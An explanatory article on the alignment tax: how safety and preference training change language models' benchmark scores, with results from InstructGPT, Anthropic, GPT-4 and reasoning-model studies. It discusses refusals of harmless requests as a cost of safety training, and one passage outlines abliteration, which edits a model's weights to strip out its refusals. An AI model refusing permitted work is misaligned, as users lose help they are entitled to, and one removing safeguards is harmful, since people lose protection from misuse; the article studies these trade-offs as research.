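# Measuring the alignment tax of AI safety methods

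## What an alignment tax is and what it is measured against

An alignment tax is any loss of performance or extra use of resources that comes from making an AI system aligned or safe, relative to the same system without that work. An aligned system, roughly, does what its developers and users intend and avoids harming people. The tax may take the form of answers the system now gets wrong, extra computing power, slower replies, paid human labour, or months of delay before release. LessWrong, a forum with many posts on AI alignment, lists developer time, extra compute and decreased performance among its forms.

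The size of the tax matters because developers compete. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid a tax because it gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

### Origin of the term

The earliest use of *alignment tax* recorded in Wiktionary is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent. The tax, he said, was "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the entry, he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer.

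Yudkowsky had already described a version of it as a delay. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page dates his essay to February 2017, and a copy is now on the Alignment Forum as *aligning adds time*. He imagines two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every possible shortcut. He claims the careful project will ordinarily take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He argues by analogy with space probes, rockets and NASA software, which he puts at 100 times the usual cost per line. He also lists tasks that only a careful team would take on, such as building monitoring tools and having people approve major steps. The essay is a forecast about machines that nobody had built and contains no measurements.

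Christiano's version covers more than delay, but it applies only to alignment, meaning whether the system tries to do what people want, and not to competence. Rohin Shah noted this limit in Christiano's diagram in a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the post containing Christiano's slides, and described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". Later writers have used the term more loosely, and many now count content restrictions and refusals.

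Christiano also distinguished two responses to the tax. The first is to pay it, meaning that companies or governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The EA Forum includes in this both persuading individual actors to pay and helping groups coordinate so that they can. The second is to reduce the tax, either by speeding up work on algorithms that people already know how to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

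LessWrong describes two limiting cases. With no tax, the aligned system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. LessWrong expects the actual tax to fall between the two, but it could also be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes the old prediction that safe AI must cost significantly more than an equally capable unaligned system. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the tax vary with how capable the technology is, so a low tax on a weak system may not mean a low tax on a strong one.

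### Three types of tax

Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, sorted the costs into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with conservative safety restrictions, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and saw wider adoption, although Leike cautions that the products differed in other ways too. A performance tax can be measured in lost points on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), refusals of harmless requests, and added latency (the time a user waits for a reply). Leike proposes to express lost performance as the extra inference compute, the computing power a model uses each time it answers, needed to recover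 it.

A development tax is the researchers' time, training compute, and payment for human feedback that go into aligning a model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and Leike's rough guess is that the whole alignment effort came to 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost.

A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For example, InstructGPT's training involved a sequence of steps, each with its own debugging, and took about nine months for GPT-3.

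Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had earlier made nearly the same distinctions, asking whether a safe system can compete on performance, cost and date. One of his scenarios shows that the importance of a delay depends on the circumstances, which a single total would hide. Suppose the first AI system past some threshold improves so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A rival that is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, would then lose. In a slowly growing economy of many AI systems, the same 100 days would hardly matter.

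### How developers make a language model

To measure an alignment tax, a researcher has to know at which stage of a model's development the safety work happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by over 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages.

Developing a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples to predict what comes next in a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretrained model, or base model, contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with more questions, because it has been trained only to continue text.

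Next, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT. Preference training follows, using judgements of which answers are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. An algorithm then adjusted the language model so that the reward model scored its answers higher. Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

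Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests and, ideally, to keep answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Developers may mix it into other training stages instead of running it as a separate last step. The contents list of *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, runs from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning to reinforcement learning, with no separate safety stage. According to the breakdown of Olmo 3's data reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), two safety datasets contribute about 60,000 of the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and about 14,000 of the 150,000 preference pairs. No copy of a model trained this way exists from just before safety training, so anyone who wants that baseline has to train it separately.

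The last stage is deployment, when the developer builds the model into a product and monitors the product's use after release. The product often includes classifiers, which are programs that detect and block harmful text in the model's inputs or outputs. Classifiers and monitoring don't change the model, so their baseline is the same model with these safeguards switched off. Their alignment tax is mainly extra inference compute, latency and wrongly blocked requests.

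### The choice of baseline

For performance, the basic formula is a subtraction:

alignment tax = score of the baseline − score of the safer model

Both models take the same test. A positive result means the safety work lowered the score, and a negative result means the safer model did better. Leike defines the tax separately for each capability, so one model can have a tax in translation and none in arithmetic.

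The baseline for an alignment tax should be the same system without the safety work, but often the developer has not published such a system, or never made one, so researchers use a substitute. The four main candidates are the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, a model trained only to be helpful, and the finished model with its refusals removed.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In an invented example, a company's finished, safe model scores 70 out of 100 on a mathematics test. The pretrained model it was built from scored 58, then 70 after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, before any safety examples were added. The company also trained a helpful-only model in the same way as the finished one, but without safety examples at any stage, and it scores 74.

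| Baseline | Baseline's score | Safe model's score | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 58 | 70 | −12 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Model trained only to be helpful | 74 | 70 | +4 |

The safe model is the same in every row. Its 12-point gain over the pretrained model comes from learning to follow instructions, which the company would have taught it anyway, so the gain shouldn't be credited to alignment. The middle row shows zero because preference training for helpfulness added four points and the safety examples took four away. The bottom row measures the effect of the safety examples, and the top row shows whether post-training as a whole made the model worse at mathematics.

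Early work mostly used the pretrained model as the baseline. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) asked whether aligned models are weaker than "raw or unaligned models". Their alignment method was just a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, so they could test the same model with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On Lambada, a language-prediction test, it imposed a small tax that did not depend much on size. Whether the prompt helped or hurt therefore depended on the model and the test, even though the baseline was always the unprompted model. They also warned that heavier interventions than a prompt might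 well impose a larger tax.

The choice of measure mattered as much for InstructGPT. RLHF lowered scores relative to GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. But on tasks that customers submitted, their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, so the tax by that measure was negative.

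Comparisons with pretrained models remain common. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares 120 pairs of pretrained and aligned models, each pair from the same provider, on how well they predict human choices in games. Such comparisons are convenient when a company has released both versions, but they measure the combined effect of everything done after pretraining, of which safety is only one part.

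An instruction-tuned model may be further from the right baseline than it looks, because its name doesn't indicate how much safety training it has had. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses pretrained models for its main analysis because the companies that released the instruction-tuned versions do not disclose their alignment data. One of those versions, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of a test set of harmful requests, while others refused far more. If a researcher adds safety training to a released instruction-tuned model, comparing its scores before and after measures only the loss in capability from the added training and leaves out the unknown loss from any earlier safety training.

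The helpful-only model is the most direct baseline for measuring the alignment tax, but also the most expensive to obtain. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, built a small example. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with open weights (anyone can download its parameters), on the same 60,000 instructions in several languages. One copy then received 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. This kept the amount of data equal, but the safer copy saw fewer ordinary instructions, which could account for some of the difference between them. Yoon and colleagues consider the same experiment prohibitively expensive for full-scale models, and outsiders also lack the companies' safety data.

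For their main experiment, they therefore removed the refusals from finished models. Abliteration, the technique they used, relies on the finding that refusals go together with one direction in a model's internal activity. Researchers alter the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction, and it largely stops refusing. This needs no training data, but it does need access to the weights, which rules out most commercial models. The edited model is also only a proxy for one without safety training. Safety training may have made answers vaguer in ways that removing refusals does not undo, and the edit may damage other abilities. Either flaw would weaken the baseline and make the tax look smaller than it is.

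Yoon and colleagues compared the two approaches within the Qwen3 family. They measured how often a judging model found the baseline's answer to a harmless request more helpful than the safer model's. For English, the estimates were nearly the same, at 57.9% with the specially trained pair and 57.4% with abliteration. For Chinese, they were 41.5% and 55.6%. Yoon and colleagues attribute this gap to the heavy use of Chinese in the released model's own alignment training, which their small pair did not have. That seems plausible, but the choice of baseline alone cannot be held responsible for the 14-point difference, because the abliterated model also had four times as many parameters.

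## Benchmark scores before and after preference training

The simplest way to look for a performance tax is to test a model before and after preference training. Both versions have the same architecture and pretraining, so any difference beyond chance comes from the training in between. If the developer saves copies during preference training, testing them also shows when a skill starts to decline.

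The scores combine the effects of helpfulness and safety training, and they also depend on how the test presents its questions. A zero-shot test gives the model only the question, perhaps with an instruction, while a few-shot test gives it some solved examples first. A pretrained model may have the knowledge to answer a question but fail the zero-shot test because it doesn't recognise the task. If preference training raises the zero-shot score but not the few-shot score, the model has probably become easier to use without becoming more capable.

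### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

Ouyang and colleagues tested three sizes of InstructGPT. The table gives few-shot scores, out of 100, for models of the largest size, 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP's questions often require counting or comparing numbers. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the ending that best completes a short description. The translation score, BLEU, measures how closely the output matches a human translation.

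| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain RLHF lowered all four scores relative to GPT-3, including drops of 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Scores on some other tests rose, including from 61 to 71 on RTE, which measures whether a model can tell if a passage supports a conclusion.

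The last column shows OpenAI's remedy, which was to keep training the model on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Training then tries to maximise this objective:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π_new(z)

x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's score for y. π_new(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π_old(y|x) is its probability under the supervised model that training started from. The β term penalises the model for drifting from the supervised one. The γ term, which plain RLHF lacks, rewards the model for giving a high probability to z, a passage of pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for each reinforcement-learning episode, which doubled the training time.

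Mixing pretraining data into RLHF brought the SQuADv2 score back to GPT-3's level and raised HellaSwag above it, but translation stayed three points below. Labellers liked the answers about as much as those from plain RLHF. Some zero-shot scores recovered less. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, plain RLHF 13.1 and RLHF with the mix only 15.2. The supervised model scored 15.8 on the same test, so most of the loss probably came from supervised fine-tuning. That attribution is approximate because the RLHF runs started from other models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned with some pretraining data mixed in.

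Strengthening the drift penalty, a simpler fix, didn't work. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2.0, 100 times its usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, few of which resemble these benchmarks.

Scores also depended on the length of training. When the smallest model trained for twice as long with the pretraining mix, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. A single before-and-after comparison can therefore show a gain or a loss, depending on when the developer stops training.

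### Larger models

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much more favourable result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They asked whether alignment training compromises a model's capabilities, and answered "an almost-categorical no" for large models.

Bai and colleagues collected separate sets of human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained models of many sizes on both. For each size, they averaged accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. RLHF lowered the average of the small models, a loss they call a severe alignment tax. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than the pretrained versions on zero-shot tests and equally well on few-shot ones. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the one exception to the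 improvement. Their procedure was simpler than that of Ouyang and colleagues, who had relied on mixing pretraining data into RLHF.

Askell and colleagues had seen a similar change with model size on Python tests when they used only a prompt. Bai and colleagues' partial explanation is that larger models learn more efficiently from fine-tuning and are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones. The data may also have favoured the large models, because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and the examples therefore resembled what a large model would write. The multiple-choice format, which listed the possible answers, also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Bai and colleagues warn against extrapolating from alignment experiments on small models.

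In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The average went from 73.7% to 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially altered the model's capability.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. The quantitative Graduate Record Examination score rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, and the score on a chemistry olympiad exam rose from 51.7% to 63.3%. SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, and SAT writing from 90.9% to 84.1%. Some of this is surely noise, since ten points on a 40-question exam is four questions. Still, real gains in some subjects may offset real losses in others when the scores are averaged. The comparison also excludes written answers. OpenAI thought it was hard to compare the two versions fairly on those because its method of collecting them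 probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

### Reward against forgotten skills

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the tax over the course of training in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that took little compute to train and had public pretraining data. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and used the result as their baseline. So unlike the InstructGPT and GPT-4 comparisons, theirs starts with a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

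They then trained it on Bai and colleagues' preference data, mainly by rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model scored them. They fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, then used the fine-tuned model to write the answers for the next round.

Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax on benchmarks for common-sense question answering (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French–English translation. As training went on, the reward rose while translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling. Common-sense scores improved at first and then declined too.

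They tried many remedies. Several restrict how far training can move the model:

- stopping after fewer rounds
- penalising changes to the parameters
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which confines the changes to a small set of added parameters
- knowledge distillation, which penalises outputs that differ from the baseline's
- a larger drift penalty, of the kind that had failed for InstructGPT.

They also replayed pretraining data, as OpenAI had done, and tested a method that averages the model's parameters during training. The remedies generally reduced the tax but also lowered the reward.

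The best compromise came from model averaging, which needs no further training. It combines the two finished models parameter by parameter:

θ_average = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ

θ0 stands for all the parameters of the baseline, θ for those of the model after RLHF, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the result is the baseline, and at α = 1 it is the RLHF model. If a parameter is 0.2 in the baseline and 0.6 after RLHF, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.4.

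Each value of α gives a model with its own reward and benchmark scores. Plotting these produces a trade-off curve, which shows the best capability a method attains at each level of alignment. The curve is more informative than one score because any method can reduce its tax by aligning the model less. Suppose method A loses one point in translation and reaches a reward of 5, while method B loses three points and reaches 7. Those figures don't show which is better, but if A would lose five points to reach a reward of 7, B is better at that level. Lin and colleagues compared methods this way and found that model averaging gave a better curve than nearly all the others.

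Replay with up to four times as much pretraining data as alignment data beat model averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text, at most 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in the pretraining data, was too small a sample to cover every skill. That explanation would fit InstructGPT's few-shot results, where mixing in pretraining data fully restored scores on SQuADv2 but only partly restored them on translation.

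They then improved on plain averaging by using different values of α for different parts of the network. When they averaged only the layers nearest the input, both the reward and the benchmark scores rose. They attribute this to basic features in these layers, such as representations of words, which are useful for every task. They tested the refined version on Zephyr-7B-β, a finished seven-billion-parameter model. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and they show only how much averaging recovered, since the comparison doesn't include the model's scores before preference training.

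Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment. Under the formula, that setting keeps only a fifth of the change made by RLHF, so it would be surprising if it did not lower the reward. Perhaps α multiplies the other model in some of their experiments. A high reward is also not direct evidence that the system refuses harmful requests.

### Orthogonal gradient projection

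In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the loss of other skills during training. They reason that some of the parameter changes that make a model safer also interfere with these skills, so they remove the interfering part of each change.

Training adjusts a model using a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. Sun and colleagues compute the usual gradient on safety examples, g. They also compute gradients on small sets of reference examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. From these they build directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length one and at right angles to the others. They then subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along these directions:

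g′ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂ − …

The training step uses g′ instead of g. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and the single reference direction is (1, 0). The projected gradient is (0, 4), so the step does not change the first parameter.

For a very small step, the change in error on the reference examples is roughly the reference gradient multiplied by the step. The projection puts the two at right angles, so the product is zero. The approximation gets worse as the model moves, so Sun and colleagues recompute the directions regularly, every five steps in one of their set-ups. The projection can protect the reference skills, but it also removes any part of a safety step that would have improved them.

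The method was tested on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both released models that already followed instructions. The safety training used 10,000 examples. The fullest version used supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The table shows some of the results for Qwen. The first two rows measure safety and the others measure capability. Higher scores are better in every row.

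| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| WildChat (harmful requests) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| AdvGLUE (misleadingly altered text) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

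Ordinary safety training lowered scores by 12 points on IFEval and 11 on AdvGLUE, but by only about one on MMLU. Projection recovered nearly all the loss on IFEval and about half on AdvGLUE, with similar safety scores, but did worse than ordinary training on MMLU. This suggests the method protects skills close to the reference examples and may not protect others. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one reference direction at a time. Helpfulness examples alone barely improved SimpleQA scores, while truthfulness examples alone restored them but lowered IFEval scores.

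Sun and colleagues' headline figure is an "average gain" over the original model, which projection raised from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This figure is not a good measure of the alignment tax because it combines four safety tests with six others. Taking the mean of the ten percentage changes in the published scores also gives the same figure, so a small change in a very low score can have a large effect on it. For Qwen, SimpleQA's rise from 0.5% to 3.0% accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. For Llama, the same test contributes more than the entire improvement. Sun and colleagues do warn readers to interpret the average together with the individual scores, which support a more modest claim for the method.

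Llama's results are also harder to interpret because the safety levels differ. Ordinary training lowered its IFEval score from 67.3 to 43.3, and projection brought it back to 57.7. But its WildChat safety score was 45.8 with projection and 59.4 without, so some of the recovered capability may have come from weaker safety training. A matched-safety comparison, which measures the capability losses of two methods at the same measured level of safety, would separate the two effects, and Qwen's figures come close to providing one.

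Averaging and data mixing fared worse here than in the earlier work. Averaging Qwen's parameters with those of the original model kept IFEval at 60.4 but cut the StrongReject score to 73.4. Mixing in 10,000 general examples gave 56.9 on IFEval and 73.2 on StrongReject. Each result comes from a single setting, and other points on the trade-off curves might be better. Projection lengthened supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, and data mixing took over four hours.

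Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Supervised safety training lowered IFEval by 5 points on the smallest model, 3 on the middle one and 7 on the largest, so the alignment tax did not shrink steadily with size. All three models have fewer than the 13 billion parameters at which Bai and colleagues found gains. Sun and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

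### The argument for a negative tax

Bai and colleagues called their large models' gains "alignment bonuses" and saw little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. If such gains were general, the alignment tax would be negative, and developers would have a commercial reason to align their models even if they didn't care about safety.

These gains may come from learning to follow instructions and have little to do with safety. Bai and colleagues' own results support this explanation. The improvement appeared in zero-shot tests but vanished in few-shot ones, where the pretrained model could infer the task from the examples. Their coding experiment also supports this explanation. They took models already fine-tuned on Python and trained them with RLHF on conversations that contained almost no code. The large models got slightly better at writing Python functions, which Bai and colleagues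 attributed to better instruction-following. But the model without RLHF did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

The same objection applies to some of the losses. Bai and colleagues point out that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it offered tips. Its 18-point drop on SQuADv2 came from training on human preferences for helpful answers, so it is very weak evidence of how much teaching a model to refuse would lower its scores.

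A fairer test starts with a model that already follows instructions. Lin and colleagues ran such a test and found losses, although their model was small and they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports a similar experiment with Vicuna, a family of instruction-tuned models. Reinforcement learning with some rewards caused a severe tax on a collection of zero-shot language tasks. The tax was smaller when the reward distinguished between types of request, so part of it may come from poor reward design and be avoidable.

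Sun and colleagues' experiment best isolates the effect of safety training, because the added training used only safety data. In the fullest version without projection, most capability scores fell. Llama's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, but this is weak evidence of improved reasoning because each question has four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%.

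Truthfulness scores are better evidence for a negative tax. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time, and InstructGPT did so 69% of the time. Honesty is one of the aims of alignment and makes a model more useful, so the safer model is also the better product in this respect.

Bai and colleagues trained one model to be helpful and another to be both helpful and harmless, and crowdworkers rated answers from both. But their benchmark averages compare the second model with the pretrained model, so they don't isolate the effect of harmlessness training. Their reward models give indirect evidence of that effect. When the researchers increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

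## Benchmark scores of reasoning models before and after safety training

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers can make one by training an instruction-following model on worked solutions to hard problems. This often makes the model less safe, so several research groups have added safety training afterwards. In some of their experiments, benchmark scores fell much further than InstructGPT's had.

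### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its makers had fine-tuned Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, on examples of step-by-step reasoning.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned all the parameters of s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the examples five times. They did this separately with examples from two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they created, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, an existing dataset, the refusals follow several paragraphs of reasoning about the particular request, written by a larger reasoning model.

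The table shows accuracy on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, as judged by a moderation model.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
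| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy by about half. The resulting model did worse on all three tests than Qwen-32B-Instruct, so the safety training more than cancelled the benefit of the reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests. Huang and colleagues called the loss of reasoning accuracy the safety tax and concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training.

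The safety training took little compute. On eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, it took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and just under 15 with SafeChain, whose examples are longer. That is about 1.3 and 2.0 GPU-hours, so nearly all of the alignment tax in this experiment was lost performance.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models made from Qwen-32B-Instruct, but measured accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 55.6% to 40.4% and that of LIMO from 49.5% to 34.8%, and it brought both models' harmful scores below 7. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only one point, but the model's harmful score stayed high, falling from 50.7 to 42.1. LIMO lost eight points of accuracy with SafeChain and became no safer, with a harmful score of 29.5 before and 30.5 after.

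### Which losses are larger than chance

Some of these tests are short. On AIME24, a fall from 40% to 30% means that the model solved 9 problems instead of 12. The standard error, a measure of how much a score would vary by chance with a different sample of questions, is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The standard error is 8.9 percentage points for 12 out of 30 and 8.4 for 9 out of 30. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 12.2 points, which is larger than the 10-point drop. As a rule of thumb, a drop of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

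| Test | Safety data | Correct answers | Drop (points) | Standard error of the drop | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | DirectRefusal | 12 → 4 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| AIME24 | SafeChain | 12 → 9 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | DirectRefusal | 116 → 70 | 23.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| GPQA | SafeChain | 116 → 102 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| MATH500 | DirectRefusal | 458 → 244 | 42.8 | 2.6 | 16.7 |
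| MATH500 | SafeChain | 458 → 437 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

All three losses with DirectRefusal exceed sampling error. With SafeChain, only the smallest loss does, and only barely, because it is on MATH500, which has the most questions. The seven-point fall in the SafeChain average is 1.6 standard errors. For the other two models, both DirectRefusal losses are about three standard errors, while LIMO's eight-point loss with SafeChain is 1.6.

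This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. Comparing the models question by question would usually be more precise, but the AIME24 drop could still easily be due to chance. Even if the model lost three problems and gained none, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance. The 14-question drop on GPQA could be statistically significant, since it would reach two standard errors if exactly one of the two models was right on no more than 49 of the 198 questions.

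DirectRefusal clearly does serious damage to s1.1-32B, but the size of the damage is uncertain, partly because training runs and test procedures differ. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, also trained the model on DirectRefusal, apparently with the same main settings. Its GPQA score again ended at 35%, but its MATH500 score fell by 18 points, from 92.6% to 74.4%, compared with the 43-point fall that Huang and colleagues found. Before safety training, the model solved only 8 AIME24 problems instead of 12, perhaps because Xie and colleagues limited the reasoning and answer to 5,000 tokens.

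### Safety examples in another model's words

Huang and colleagues offered a possible explanation for the DeepSeek model's one-point loss. A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they may have resembled what this model would have written itself. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to the example texts. If that probability is already fairly high, the model needs to change little, but improbable texts may require larger changes that also disturb its reasoning.

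Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, put this idea into mathematical form. Let p be the model's probability distribution over answers to a request, and let α be the probability that one of its answers passes a safety filter. Let p⁺ be the same distribution restricted to the answers that pass. For any set of training answers that all pass the filter, with distribution r:

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺)

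KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the smallest change that any such training data can require. It is 0.11 if 90% of the model's answers already pass and 2.3 if only 10% do. The second term is zero only when the training answers are distributed like the model's own acceptable answers, so using another model's answers usually adds to the distance. Lee and colleagues point out that this distance alone does not determine how well the model reasons afterwards.

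Xie and colleagues tested the explanation with a method they call distribution-grounded refinement. They asked the model to restate the reasoning and the refusal in each safety example in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, they used the original text instead. Then they fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones, with the same settings.

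Most of the experiments used s1.1-7B, a smaller version of s1.1-32B, and three datasets of about 1,000 examples each. Reasoning accuracy in the table is the average score on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. Safety is the average percentage of safe responses to three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original wording | Safety, rewritten |
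|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, over half of that from R1-ACT and a fifth of that from STAR-1, but a sizeable tax remained in every run. Safety stayed at a similar level, so weaker safety training can explain little of the recovery. On s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal raised the reasoning average from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% before safety training, and lowered the safety average from 97.0% to 93.9%.

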